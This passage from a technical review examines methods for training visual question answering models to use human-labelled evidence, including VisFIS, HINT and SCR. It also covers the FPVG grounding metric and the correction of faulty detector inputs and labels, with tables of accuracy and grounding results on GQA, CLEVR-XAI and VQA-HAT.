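To find out whether training had changed how UpDn uses the picture, Ying and colleagues used three "right for the right reasons" metrics, all based on human labels of the evidence:

- **Relevant-only accuracy** is the share of questions the model answers correctly from the relevant regions alone.
- **Invariance** is how often the model keeps its answer when random irrelevant regions are added to the relevant ones.
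- **Irrelevant-only confidence** is the average probability of the model's chosen answer when it has only irrelevant regions. Lower is better.

The table shows these metrics for CLEVR-XAI, in percent. The last column is the rank correlation between human scores and keep-one-in explanations, times 100.

| Objectives | OOD accuracy | Relevant-only accuracy | Invariance | Irrelevant-only confidence | Agreement with human scores |
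|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 36.80 | 48.8 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 28.8 |
| Random region removal | 39.08 | 73.6 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 17.3 |
| Relevant-only | 40.91 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 81.4 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 | 10.8 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Importance penalty | 38.88 | 45.3 | 76.3 | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 41.61 | 61.2 | 79.5 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| Relevant-only + alignment | 41.63 | 78.6 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 35.7 |
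| Relevant-only + uncertainty | 41.54 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 41.7 | 23.4 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.78 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 43.6 | 22.7 |

Alignment alone raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.8 points, the most of any single objective. The two objectives that act only on answers together raised it by 4.7 points, and adding the two gradient objectives raised it by another 2.2. On this split, training both behaviour and gradients worked better than training either alone, although VisFIS's accuracy has a margin of error of about ±1.1 points.

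The gain from alignment alone is not directly comparable with HINT's 1.2-point gain. The alignment-only experiment used expected gradients, which also trained the model on some partly blanked regions. HINT aligned plain gradients, with a ranking loss and a much smaller weight. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between the two gains.

Each behavioural objective corrects a problem caused by the other. Training on relevant regions alone raised the model's confidence when it had only irrelevant ones from 55% to 81%, because it had learned always to produce an answer from a partial image. Training with the uncertainty objective alone reduced that confidence to 4%, but it also reduced accuracy with relevant regions to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to be unsure whenever anything was missing. With both objectives, the model answered 78% of questions correctly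 from the relevant regions and had a confidence of 42% with the irrelevant ones.

Changing a model's explanation can have little effect on its behaviour. The importance penalty is supposed to make the model ignore irrelevant regions, but invariance to those regions fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.3%. Ying and colleagues also tried training invariance directly, by penalising any change in the model's output when irrelevant regions were added. Invariance rose to 93.1%, but out-of-distribution accuracy fell to 35.9%, so the more stable answers were not more accurate.

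Training both behaviour and gradients does not guarantee a gain either. Chang and colleagues' method trained both but scored only 17.98% on VQA-HAT's out-of-distribution test, 10.8 points below UpDn alone. The reason may be that it shuffles irrelevant regions. When Ying and colleagues compared ways of replacing regions in an early version of VisFIS, shuffling gave 46.1% accuracy on held-out questions, while using values of −1 gave 70.7%.

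### The same combination in image classifiers

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* offers evidence from a different task. For each training image, its method finds the small change to the irrelevant pixels that most worsens the model's answer, then trains the model to answer correctly despite that change. This is behavioural training because it acts on the model's answers rather than on an explanation of them.

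Behavioural training, here on images with altered backgrounds or patches, improved accuracy more than a gradient penalty did on two tasks, but adding the penalty to it helped on only one. On photographs of plant leaves, where the background revealed the label, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty, 78.5% with altered backgrounds and 76.7% with both. On skin lesions, where a coloured patch appears only beside harmless ones, the worst group's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.2% with the penalty, 64.4% with altered patches and 67.5% with both.

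The paper also uses a simple linear model to show why a gradient penalty can still add something. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the correct answer in training, while the one relevant feature equals it plus random noise with variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of

w = K / (K + D)

and the irrelevant ones a combined weight of D / (K + D). If K is 10 and there are 10 irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets half of the total weight. If there are 990, it gets 1%. The random changes largely cancel when the model averages over many features, so the model can keep relying on them. A gradient penalty acts on every irrelevant feature at once, which may be why it helped most in tests where irrelevant pixels covered half of the image.

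### Why did plain gradients work best?

The final version of VisFIS uses the plain summed gradient for both explanation objectives. Ying and colleagues call this surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with how poorly the gradient does in removal tests.

However, the evidence that plain gradients are better is weak. With the complete set of objectives, they gave 72.55% accuracy on held-out CLEVR-XAI questions, against 72.43% for expected gradients and 71.92% for keep-one-in, averaged over five runs. The 0.12-point difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Those two also differed in both the type of gradient and the answer being explained, which was the correct answer for plain gradients and the predicted one for expected gradients.

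When alignment was the only added objective, the order was reversed. Expected gradients gave 71.80%, plain gradients 71.03% and attention weights 71.07%. One possible reason is that expected gradients help partly by training the model on blanked regions. The other objectives in VisFIS already do this, so expected gradients would add less there.

A training signal can be useful without being a faithful explanation. It only has to change the weights in a way that improves the answers, and an exact gradient that takes little compute could do that better than a noisy estimate of a more faithful explanation. VisFIS's accuracy therefore does not show that its gradients identify the evidence the model uses.

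### When plausibility goes with correct answers

Across Ying and colleagues' UpDn models for CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility (how well a model's explanations agree with people's) was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. Selvaraju and colleagues had assumed that a model becomes more accurate as this agreement increases. VisFIS had the highest accuracy, but its explanations were less plausible than those of UpDn alone (22.7 against 28.8).

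Plausibility is much more strongly related to correctness for individual predictions, but only where the explanation is faithful by the removal tests. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rises from about 12.5% to about 90% as plausibility increases.

One would expect this if the removal tests work. When a model is asked about bananas and a faithful explanation highlights the awning, the model used the awning, so its answer is likely to be wrong. If the explanation is unfaithful, the model may have used the bananas. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answers that a cat's eyes are yellow, although its explanation is implausible. Because the explanation is also unfaithful, it gives no reason to doubt the answer.

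Models whose explanations are implausible on average can therefore still be accurate. For these models, 51% of the least plausible explanations were in the worst category for faithfulness and 22% were in the best. For models whose explanations were moderately plausible on average, the figures were 2% and 85%. An implausible explanation from the first group of models often reflects the explanation method more than the model.

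Ying and colleagues found similar trends, some of them weaker, on the other datasets and with LXMERT, but they caution that the trends are "not necessarily causal". Easy questions could produce the same pattern. If a picture contains one large, obvious object, the model is likely to answer correctly, the explanation is likely to highlight that object, and the model is likely to stay confident when shown only that object. Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness would then rise together without one causing another. The 12.5% and 90% figures also come from the ends of a fitted curve, where there may be few real predictions.

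Their paper nevertheless concludes that supervision appears to improve accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the correlation cannot establish it. A stronger test would compare answers to the same questions before and after training, and check whether they became correct mainly where a faithful explanation had moved to the relevant region.

### Do the metrics predict accuracy on new data?

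A model that is right for the right reasons should cope better when answer frequencies change. If so, the three metrics, measured on in-distribution questions, should help identify which models will do well out of distribution. Ying and colleagues tested this by fitting statistical models that predict out-of-distribution accuracy. For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, they fitted each statistical model on 90 trained VQA models, tested it on 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times with different selections.

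The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Information used | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant-only accuracy | 0.333 | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.553 |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
| In-distribution accuracy + all three metrics | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
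| In-distribution accuracy + average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |

In-distribution accuracy alone was a good predictor. Adding the three metrics made the prediction slightly worse in three of the four settings and slightly better on GQA. Average confidence, which requires no human labels, did at least as well as the metrics in every setting except LXMERT, where the two were practically tied.

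One likely reason is that many of these models were trained on objectives that closely match the metrics, and a metric tends to become a less reliable sign of good reasoning once training targets it directly. For example, the model trained only for uncertainty had by far the best irrelevant-only confidence, but its out-of-distribution accuracy was just 1.5 points above that of UpDn alone.

The out-of-distribution tests may also be flawed, because a model can do well on them without using the right evidence. Reich and Schultz found that, on the full-size version of the same GQA split, about two thirds of UpDn's correct out-of-distribution answers were badly grounded. Even an accurate measure of grounding would predict accuracy poorly on such a test.

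Ying and colleagues still consider the metrics sensible goals for a model, but do not recommend using them to predict how well it will generalise. A model's confidence when the bananas are missing is still some evidence of whether it needed them to answer, even if it does not predict the model's score on another test.

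## How often do the models rely on the relevant objects?

A model that needed the bananas to answer should change its answer when they are removed from the image. Reich and colleagues based a measure on this idea, called Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). It uses a model's answers to altered images to test whether the model relied on the objects marked as relevant in a dataset's annotations. FPVG doesn't use gradients, so a model can't score well merely because training has changed its gradients.

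### Three runs of each question

FPVG runs the model three times on the same question: with all the detected objects, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. If a_all, a_rel and a_irr are the three answers, then

FPVG = 1 if a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irr, and 0 otherwise

In an example from Reich, a model answers "cell phone" when given all the objects or only the relevant ones, but "cup" when given only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as well grounded because it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. The second condition catches models that ignore the picture, which would also meet the first.

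Whether the answer is right is a separate matter, which gives four categories. Suppose the bananas at the market stand are green:

| All objects | Only the bananas | Only the other objects | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | yellow | Well grounded, right |
| brown | brown | yellow | Well grounded, wrong |
| green | yellow | green | Badly grounded, right |
| yellow | yellow | yellow | Badly grounded, wrong |

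In the second row, the model uses the bananas but gets their colour wrong. In the third it uses the green awning, and in the fourth it guesses from the question. Reich and colleagues point out that a well-grounded answer may also be marked wrong because the dataset lists only one of several good answers, such as "man" but not "boy".

Reich and colleagues applied FPVG to GQA, which labels the relevant objects for most questions. A detected box counts as relevant if its overlap with a labelled object is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. It counts as irrelevant only if it covers no more than a quarter of any relevant object. Images had 91 boxes on average, of which 5 were relevant and 62 irrelevant. The remaining boxes, roughly 24 per image, met neither definition and appeared in neither partial run. They also dropped questions for which the detector had not found both relevant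 and irrelevant objects, which left 114,000 of 132,000 questions.

### Results on GQA

The table includes three models not mentioned earlier. OSCAR+ is a transformer pretrained on several large collections of images and text. MMN first converts the question into a program of reasoning steps and has an extra training loss for grounding. VLR (VQA by Lattice-based Retrieval), Reich and colleagues' own model, also converts the question into a program, but then uses fixed rules to search a scene graph of the picture for the answer. All figures are percentages of questions.

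| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, relevant objects only | Accuracy, irrelevant objects only | Right and well grounded | Right but badly grounded | All well grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 15.8 | 42.2 | 25.4 |
| UpDn with HINT | 58.0 | 57.9 | 43.0 | 16.3 | 41.6 | 26.0 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 20.4 | 49.6 | 26.4 |
| MMN | 68.2 | 64.4 | 43.9 | 21.9 | 46.3 | 28.2 |
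| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 32.6 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 24.6 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| UpDn with OSCAR+'s detector | 64.8 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 23.9 | 40.9 | 33.2 |

UpDn was well grounded on only a quarter of the questions. With every relevant object removed, its accuracy was still 44.3%, down from 58.0%.

More accurate models were not much better grounded. OSCAR+ was the most accurate model by this measure but was well grounded on 26.4% of questions. With the same detector, UpDn was 5 points less accurate than OSCAR+ but 7 points better grounded.

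HINT added only 0.6 points to UpDn's grounding, although Reich and colleagues trained it with the same GQA labels that define relevance in FPVG. They also trained each model five times on a smaller sample of GQA, where the median grounding was 17.5% for UpDn and 18.1% for HINT. Single runs differed from the median by up to 0.9 points for UpDn and 1.2 for HINT, so HINT may have made no difference. Reich and colleagues did not measure how much HINT changed the gradients in these models, so the gradients may hardly have changed, or they may have changed without affecting what the model relied on.

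VisFIS raised UpDn's score by 7 points on the full dataset and by nearly 8 on the smaller one. Some of that gain may come from training the model on images with only relevant or only irrelevant objects, the same kinds of image that FPVG uses to test it. Accuracy with only relevant objects rose by 5 points, while accuracy with only irrelevant ones fell by just 1.

Reich also trained VisFIS with shuffled importance scores and tested it on about 17,000 GQA questions whose answers name an object. Ordinary UpDn was right on 40.6% of these questions and well grounded on 32.8%. With correct scores, VisFIS raised these figures to 42.6% and 41.4%. With shuffled scores, accuracy was 40.5%, about the same as ordinary UpDn's, but only 27.4% of the answers were well grounded. Training on the wrong evidence can therefore damage grounding without visibly affecting accuracy, so equal accuracy in a random-cue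 control does not establish equal grounding. For HINT, the difference in grounding was probably small, since even the correct labels hardly improved its FPVG score.

### Checking FPVG against other measures

FPVG is plausible by definition, because it takes the relevant objects from the dataset's annotations. To check whether it is also faithful, Reich and colleagues compared its two groups of questions using attention, leave-one-out and Grad-CAM rankings of the objects for UpDn. For a question with N relevant objects, they calculated the percentage of those objects among each method's top N. They did the same for the irrelevant objects, where a low percentage is better for a well-grounded question.

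| Method | Relevant objects, well-grounded questions | Relevant objects, badly grounded questions | Irrelevant objects, well-grounded questions | Irrelevant objects, badly grounded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9 | 26.6 | 16.7 | 51.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8 | 16.0 | 52.0 | 71.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4 | 8.5 | 53.7 | 67.4 |

Every difference is in the expected direction, but Grad-CAM's scores on relevant objects barely differ between the two groups. Both scores are only slightly better than chance, since about 5 objects in 91 are relevant and a random ranking would score about 5%.

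Grad-CAM appears to do better on irrelevant objects, with a gap of 14 points. But a random ranking scores higher on this measure when more of the objects are irrelevant. If well-grounded questions tend to be about objects that fill much of the picture, they will have fewer irrelevant boxes, and even a random ranking would show a gap.

The table can't prove both that FPVG is faithful and that Grad-CAM isn't, because each conclusion partly depends on an assumption about the other measure's quality. Leave-one-out isn't a fully independent check either, since it removes objects as FPVG does. Attention is the most useful comparison because it comes from the unaltered image, and it agreed with FPVG best. If Grad-CAM were right and FPVG wrong, attention would have to be wrong in much the same way as FPVG.

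### Grounding when the answer frequencies change

On the smaller GQA sample, UpDn's median accuracy fell from 51.4% on the in-distribution test to 30.8% on the out-of-distribution test, but the share of well-grounded answers rose slightly, from 17.5% to 19.3%. The model relied on the relevant objects at least as often on the second test, and its accuracy fell because its guesses were wrong more often.

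Reich and colleagues report the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Converted to percentages, the ratios give the following accuracies:

| Model | Well grounded, in-distribution | Well grounded, out-of-distribution | Badly grounded, in-distribution | Badly grounded, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57 | 44 | 53 | 30 |
| UpDn with HINT | 58 | 46 | 53 | 30 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 58 | 46 | 55 | 32 |
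| MMN | 66 | 55 | 53 | 36 |
| VLR | 66 | 68 | 52 | 51 |

For every model except VLR, accuracy fell much further on badly grounded questions than on well-grounded ones. Reich and colleagues conclude that poor grounding does more harm when the answer frequencies change, which makes sense because a model that doesn't use the relevant objects has to guess. But UpDn lost about 14 points even on well-grounded questions, and VisFIS lost about as much despite its better grounding.

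The table also helps explain why grounding and accuracy are so loosely related across models. MMN was well grounded slightly less often than UpDn on the out-of-distribution test (17.9% against 19.3%), but it made better use of the relevant objects when it relied on them, answering 55% of those questions correctly, compared with UpDn's 44%.

The models were right more often here when they were well grounded, but most of their right answers were badly grounded. On the out-of-distribution test, UpDn was badly grounded on about 81% of questions and got 30% of those right. It was therefore right but badly grounded on about 24% of all questions, and both right and well grounded on only 8%.

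### Do out-of-distribution tests require grounding?

Reich and Schultz developed a framework called Visually Grounded Reasoning to judge whether a benchmark can be passed without grounding. They call a test shortcut-free if a right answer always requires two things:

right answer → good grounding and correct reasoning

According to Reich, Kervadec (2021) defined reasoning as the opposite of exploiting biases and proposed measuring it by out-of-distribution accuracy. Reich objects that this does not account for grounding separately. If a model answers a question about the green bananas by correctly recognising that the awning is green, its answer still counts as right even though it used the wrong object.

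Nobody has a direct measure of reasoning, but FPVG measures grounding directly, which is enough to test the benchmark. If a right answer requires good grounding, then no answer should be both right and badly grounded. It follows arithmetically that accuracy should equal the share of answers that are right and well grounded, and that it should never exceed the total share of well-grounded answers. These two predictions are therefore not additional evidence. Reich allows for a few exceptions in practice because of labelling errors and lucky matches.

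In three out-of-distribution tests, Reich found that 27% to 37% of questions had correct but badly grounded answers. GQA-CP-large applies the VQA-CP procedure to GQA, and VQA-HAT-CP applies it to questions with human attention maps. GQA-OOD keeps GQA's training set unchanged and tests models on answers that are rare for their type of question. In these experiments, the models received word vectors for each object's detected name and attributes instead of the detector's usual features.

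| Test | Model | Accuracy | Right and well grounded | Right but badly grounded | All well grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-CP-large | UpDn | 45.5 | 13.8 | 31.7 | 22.0 |
| GQA-CP-large | LXMERT | 53.4 | 16.4 | 37.0 | 23.4 |
| GQA-OOD | UpDn | 42.9 | 15.6 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| GQA-OOD | LXMERT | 46.8 | 15.8 | 30.9 | 24.9 |
| VQA-HAT-CP | UpDn | 35.9 | 6.3 | 34.6 | 12.0 |

In the GQA rows, the two kinds of right answer add up to the accuracy. In the VQA-HAT-CP row they add up to 40.8%, while the accuracy is 35.9%, because VQA accuracy gives partial credit. An answer that n of the ten annotators gave scores n/3, up to 1. An answer from a single annotator therefore scores a third of a point, but FPVG's categories count it as fully right. This makes the share of right but badly grounded answers somewhat too high in this row. Even if the whole 5-point discrepancy belonged to that category,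 about 30% would remain, so partial credit does not explain the result.

In the corresponding in-distribution tests, right but badly grounded answers were even more common, at between 44% and 50% of questions. Changing the answer frequencies makes guessing less successful, but a model can still get most of its right answers without good grounding. Whether out-of-distribution accuracy rises is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has started to use the relevant objects.

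Not every right but badly grounded answer comes from a shortcut. VLR follows fixed rules and was about as accurate out of distribution (56.4%) as in distribution (55.6%), so it hardly depends on answer frequencies. Yet on the out-of-distribution test from the smaller GQA sample, the published ratios imply that about 31% of VLR's answers were right but badly grounded, compared with 24% for UpDn. Yes/no questions are one likely source, because a rule-based system that can't find an object may answer "no", which is often right anyway.

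On GQA-AUG, an altered test that asks only for the names of objects, the share of right but badly grounded answers was about 4% for both UpDn and VLR. This share evidently depends heavily on the questions, which supports Reich's criticism of the benchmarks but also means that FPVG does not measure how often a particular model took a shortcut.

### What FPVG can get wrong

FPVG requires the answer to change when the model can't see the relevant objects, so it can understate grounding in a model that guesses well. Suppose a model uses a bunch of yellow bananas to answer "yellow", but would also guess "yellow" without seeing them. FPVG counts this as bad grounding, although the bananas may well have determined the original answer.

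Such cases could be common. In an appendix, Reich and colleagues dropped the second condition and required only that an answer stay the same with the relevant objects alone. UpDn's median score on the smaller GQA sample rose from 17.5% to 77.6%, so it gave the same answer in all three runs on roughly 60% of the questions. For some of those answers the model ignored the picture, and for others it used the picture but the answer matched its guess. FPVG cannot distinguish the two. VLR gave the same answer in all three runs on about 42% of questions, so even a system with hardly any language prior often fails the second condition.

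Reich and colleagues defend the second condition partly because the ranking of models became less reasonable without it. MMN fell to last place and VLR came out close to UpDn, although MMN and VLR both have mechanisms meant to improve grounding. This is weak support, since it assumes those mechanisms work. The better argument is that a model that ignored the picture completely would score 100% without the condition.

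FPVG is also a yes-or-no measure. It registers every changed answer, which an average change in confidence can miss, but it ignores how much the confidence changed. If removing the bananas lowers the model's confidence in "yellow" from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "yellow" and FPVG records bad grounding. If the model's confidence in one of two likely answers falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes and FPVG may record good grounding. Reporting the fall in confidence alongside FPVG would show that the first fall was much larger.

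Incomplete labels also cause errors. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a soccer player's jersey, where only one player is labelled but several teammates are in the picture. The irrelevant-only run removes the labelled player and leaves the teammates, so the right colour is still visible. The model's answer stays the same, and FPVG wrongly records bad grounding. Reich notes that ruling this out would require checking that no combination of unlabelled objects reveals the answer, which is unrealistic for crowded photographs.

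The partial images are unlike anything most of the models were trained on, since an image in the relevant-only run may contain 5 objects instead of 91. This doesn't seem to hurt UpDn, whose accuracy was slightly higher with only the relevant objects than with all of them. MMN's accuracy fell by 4 points in the same run, so some of its bad grounding may therefore reflect difficulty with sparse images rather than reliance on the wrong objects.

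Scores from different detectors are hard to compare. UpDn's score rose from 25.4% to 33.2% when it used OSCAR+'s detector, a larger change than VisFIS produced. That detector found an average of 45 objects per image, 2 of them relevant, and somewhat changed which questions could be tested. Reich and colleagues recommend testing a familiar model such as UpDn with any new detector as a baseline. By that standard, OSCAR+ should be compared with UpDn's 33.2%, which makes its grounding look worse than its place in the table suggests.

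The detector also determines what information the model receives about an object. A box can be in the right place but carry the wrong content, as when the detector labels the bananas as a yellow cloth. Reich tested the same UpDn model on the same GQA questions with two definitions of relevance. The model was well grounded on 26.8% of the questions when a relevant box only had to be in the right place, but on 12.9% when its detected content also had to match the label. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that the relevant content is often missing from the model's input altogether, which would affect both training on human evidence and the tests of that training.

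## How far were faulty evidence labels to blame?

If many of the human evidence labels marked the wrong regions, training on them would be partly random, and a tie with the random-cue control would show little about what correct labels could do. Reich and Schultz argue that this happened, because earlier studies assumed without checking that the marked regions contained the information needed to answer.

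### Missing content and mismatched regions

Human labels refer to places or objects in the photograph, so an engineer has to convert them into scores for the detected regions. The usual method gives a region a high score if its box overlaps the labelled area, whatever its vector contains.

Reich and Schultz illustrate the problem with the question "What animal is in the picture?", whose answer is "cow". Suppose the detector places two boxes over the cow. The first closely fits the labelled box, but the detector has mistaken the animal in it for a horse. The detector has recognised the cow in the second box, which fits less well.

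| Detected as | Overlap with the labelled cow | Score by location | Score by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

With the location scores, HINT trains the model to be more sensitive to the "horse" region than to the "cow" region when the answer is "cow". If the detector had missed the cow, no region would contain the right information, and training would reward the model for linking a horse with the answer "cow". Errors may differ from one photograph to the next, so the model cannot learn a stable rule from such examples.

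In the GQA experiments, the model's input contained all the relevant content for only 30% of the training questions, 27% of the in-distribution test questions and 26% of the out-of-distribution test questions. Matching by location alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per training question as relevant, while matching by both location and content marked 2.6. More than half of the objects marked by location therefore lacked the right content.

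These figures come from a strict rule that requires the detector to get every relevant object's name and attributes right, choosing among 1,702 names and 617 attributes. A question can fail because of one wrong attribute that is irrelevant to the answer. The published accuracies imply that UpDn still answered about 57% of the incomplete questions correctly in distribution and 39% out of distribution. Some of those answers were surely guesses, but in other cases the incomplete content was probably enough to answer the question.

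The defence also fits SCR less well than HINT. Wu and Mooney's version of SCR for written justifications compared nouns with the detector's category names, so it took some account of content. Shrestha and colleagues used written justifications in their SCR control, and random cues still worked as well as human ones.

### Repairing the input and the labels

It is hard to tell by looking at an ordinary region vector whether it represents a cow or a horse. Reich and Schultz therefore built symbolic features, in which each part of the vector has a known meaning. One block of 300 numbers is a word vector for the object's name, another 300 represent its attributes, and four give the position of its box. Researchers can check such a vector against GQA's annotations and correct it.

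They call the correction infusion. For each training question, they look for relevant objects that the detector misrecognised or missed. If a box is in the right place but has the wrong content, they correct the name or attribute. If no box overlaps the object enough, they build a new region from the annotations. Reich explains that a new region is added to the end of the list or, when the list is full, replaces the detection whose name is least certain, provided that detection isn't relevant to the question.

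They also changed how they score regions. A region gets the maximum score if its box overlaps a relevant object by more than half and its name and attributes match. Otherwise, it gets the minimum score.

Infusion applies only to training. Every model is tested on the detector's uncorrected output, so annotations supplied during the test cannot explain a gain. But if the cow is missing from the input, even a perfectly trained model lacks the evidence it needs. Reich and Schultz therefore also report accuracy on the questions whose relevant content the detector got completely right, about 42,000 of the 161,000 out-of-distribution questions.

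Symbolic features make the repair possible, but they may also exaggerate the problem. When a detector scores "horse" only slightly above "cow", a symbolic vector keeps only the word "horse", while an ordinary vector can still contain much of what makes the animal look like a cow. HINT and SCR originally used ordinary vectors, so their inputs may have contained more of the relevant information than the 30% figure suggests.

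### What the repair added

The table gives UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy, in percent, on the questions with complete content. Attention alignment trains the model's attention weights to match the region scores. UpDn on its own does not use the scores, so its two infused figures are the same result.

| Added training | Ordinary input, scores by location | Infused input, scores by location | Infused input, scores by content |
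|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

HINT's accuracy rose by 9.3 points, but most of that rise did not depend on HINT, because UpDn gained 6.6 points from infusion alone, with no training on where the evidence was. Each method's own contribution is the difference between its accuracy and that of UpDn alone under the same conditions. By this measure, HINT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points with ordinary input and raised it by 1.6 after the full repair. SCR's contribution grew from 0.2 to 1.8 points, attention alignment's from −0.7 to 3.6, and VisFIS's from 1.7 to 6.3.

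So the methods worked better after the repair, as Reich and Schultz predicted. For HINT and SCR the evidence is weak, because the results for this dataset include only one figure per method and no measure of variation between training runs. On a smaller GQA sample, Reich found that single runs of UpDn differed from the median out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 2 points, more than HINT or SCR added here.

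The last two columns of the table show how much label quality matters once the input is clean. Better labels added 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention alignment, but only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. Many of the location labels are correct, so this comparison is not equivalent to a random-cue control. The results include no run with infused input and random cues, which would answer Shrestha and colleagues directly. Still, if faulty labels had been the main limit on HINT, correcting them should have helped it more.

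With good labels, attention alignment now beats HINT by 2 points, so gradient supervision shows no advantage over attention supervision in this test. Selvaraju and colleagues had found no benefit from attention alignment and argued that supervision has to act on gradients. Reich and Schultz attribute such negative results to the faulty conditions of earlier tests. Their own comparison may be unfair to HINT, though, because they used the settings that Ying and colleagues had chosen for ordinary input, and a different weight on HINT's loss might suit the repaired input better.

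The gains were smaller on the full out-of-distribution test, which includes questions with missing content. UpDn alone rose from 43.2% to 45.4%, HINT from 41.8% to 46.5% and VisFIS from 44.1% to 48.7%. On the full in-distribution test, infusion lowered UpDn's accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, perhaps because a model trained on corrected input is less able to handle the detector's mistakes.

Grounding also improved. Measured by FPVG with location matching, 25.3% of UpDn's answers to the complete-content questions were well grounded under ordinary training, 31.0% with infusion, 33.1% with infusion and HINT, and 36.7% with infusion and VisFIS. The last model answered 68.8% of the questions correctly, so at least 32% of its answers were correct but badly grounded. Even allowing for FPVG's bias against models that guess well, most answers were still not well grounded despite correct labels and complete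 input.

Clean input does not always make the methods effective. Reich and Schultz also trained models on features built entirely from the annotations, without the detector. UpDn alone reached 63.8% on the complete-content questions, slightly more than it did with infusion. HINT and SCR added less than a point, and VisFIS and attention alignment lowered the score. This is likely because annotated scenes contain less clutter, so the models have less to learn from the methods.

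### Changing the objects and the answer together

If infusion makes a model base its answer on the relevant objects, the answer should change when those objects change. Reich and Schultz test this in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* with GQA-AUG, which changes both the image's symbolic features and the correct answer.

Reich describes how they built the dataset from about 17,000 GQA questions whose answers name an object, such as "cat". For each question, they chose up to ten other names from the same category, such as "dog" and "bird", and changed the relevant regions to match each new answer. They kept the question's wording the same. This produced 161,000 altered questions, with an average of 4.2 changed regions each.

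A model that ignores the changed regions gives the same answer to every version of a question, and that answer can be right for only one version, so the model could score at most about 11%. Changing the answer frequencies, as VQA-CP does, sets no comparable limit, because a model can still get many questions right by guessing answers that are common under the new frequencies.

In Reich's results, UpDn scored 15.7% on the altered questions with ordinary training, not far above that ceiling, and 63.4% with infusion. Neither training method used a grounding loss. Infusion left the questions and answers in the training data unchanged, so a shift in answer frequencies did not cause the gain.

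Other models improved similarly in the same experiments. LXMERT rose from 13.3% to 58.9% and MMN from 20.7% to 58.6%. VLR, which follows fixed rules, scored 79.4%.

Unreliable input could plausibly explain the low scores under ordinary training. Suppose the name stored in the relevant region matches the correct answer in 40% of training questions, while the best guess from the question's wording is right in 50%. A model that can use only one of the two will do better by guessing from the wording. Infusion makes the stored name correct every time, so using it becomes the better option. If so, UpDn made little use of the relevant objects partly because they were a poor guide to the answer, and directing the model to them would not have made them more reliable.

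GQA-AUG favours infusion because its altered regions are built to contain the right name, as the infused training regions are, whereas ordinary training often paired an answer with the wrong name. The task is also close to copying a word from the input, which is much easier than recognising an animal in a photograph. On the original 17,000 questions, where the detector's errors remain, infusion raised UpDn's accuracy only from 40.6% to 42.4%.

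### Where the repair did not help

HINT lowered LXMERT's accuracy on the complete-content questions from the out-of-distribution test, from 64.2% to 62.0% with ordinary input and from 69.9% to 67.7% with the repair. Faulty labels therefore cannot explain the harm. SCR changed accuracy by 0.1 points after the repair and gave the same result with location scores as with content scores, so its loss probably had almost no influence on training. With the repair, only VisFIS helped, reaching 72.7%, although it had lowered accuracy by 3.3 points with ordinary input. Reich and Schultz used a small version of LXMERT that they pretrained on GQA alone, with internal vectors of 128 numbers instead of 768, so the results may not hold for the original model.

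The benefits did not carry over consistently to VQA-HAT either. These are average accuracies over five runs on the out-of-distribution questions with complete content, with the largest deviation from the average:

| Added training | Ordinary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 26.8 ± 2.6 | 28.6 ± 2.3 |
| HINT | 27.3 ± 2.4 | 28.9 ± 1.8 |
| SCR | 28.9 ± 1.4 | 28.3 ± 2.0 |
| Attention alignment | 26.7 ± 1.9 | 26.6 ± 2.9 |
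| VisFIS | 27.4 ± 3.0 | 28.6 ± 1.7 |

All the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. After the repair, VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded answers from 21.4% to 33.5% but left accuracy unchanged.

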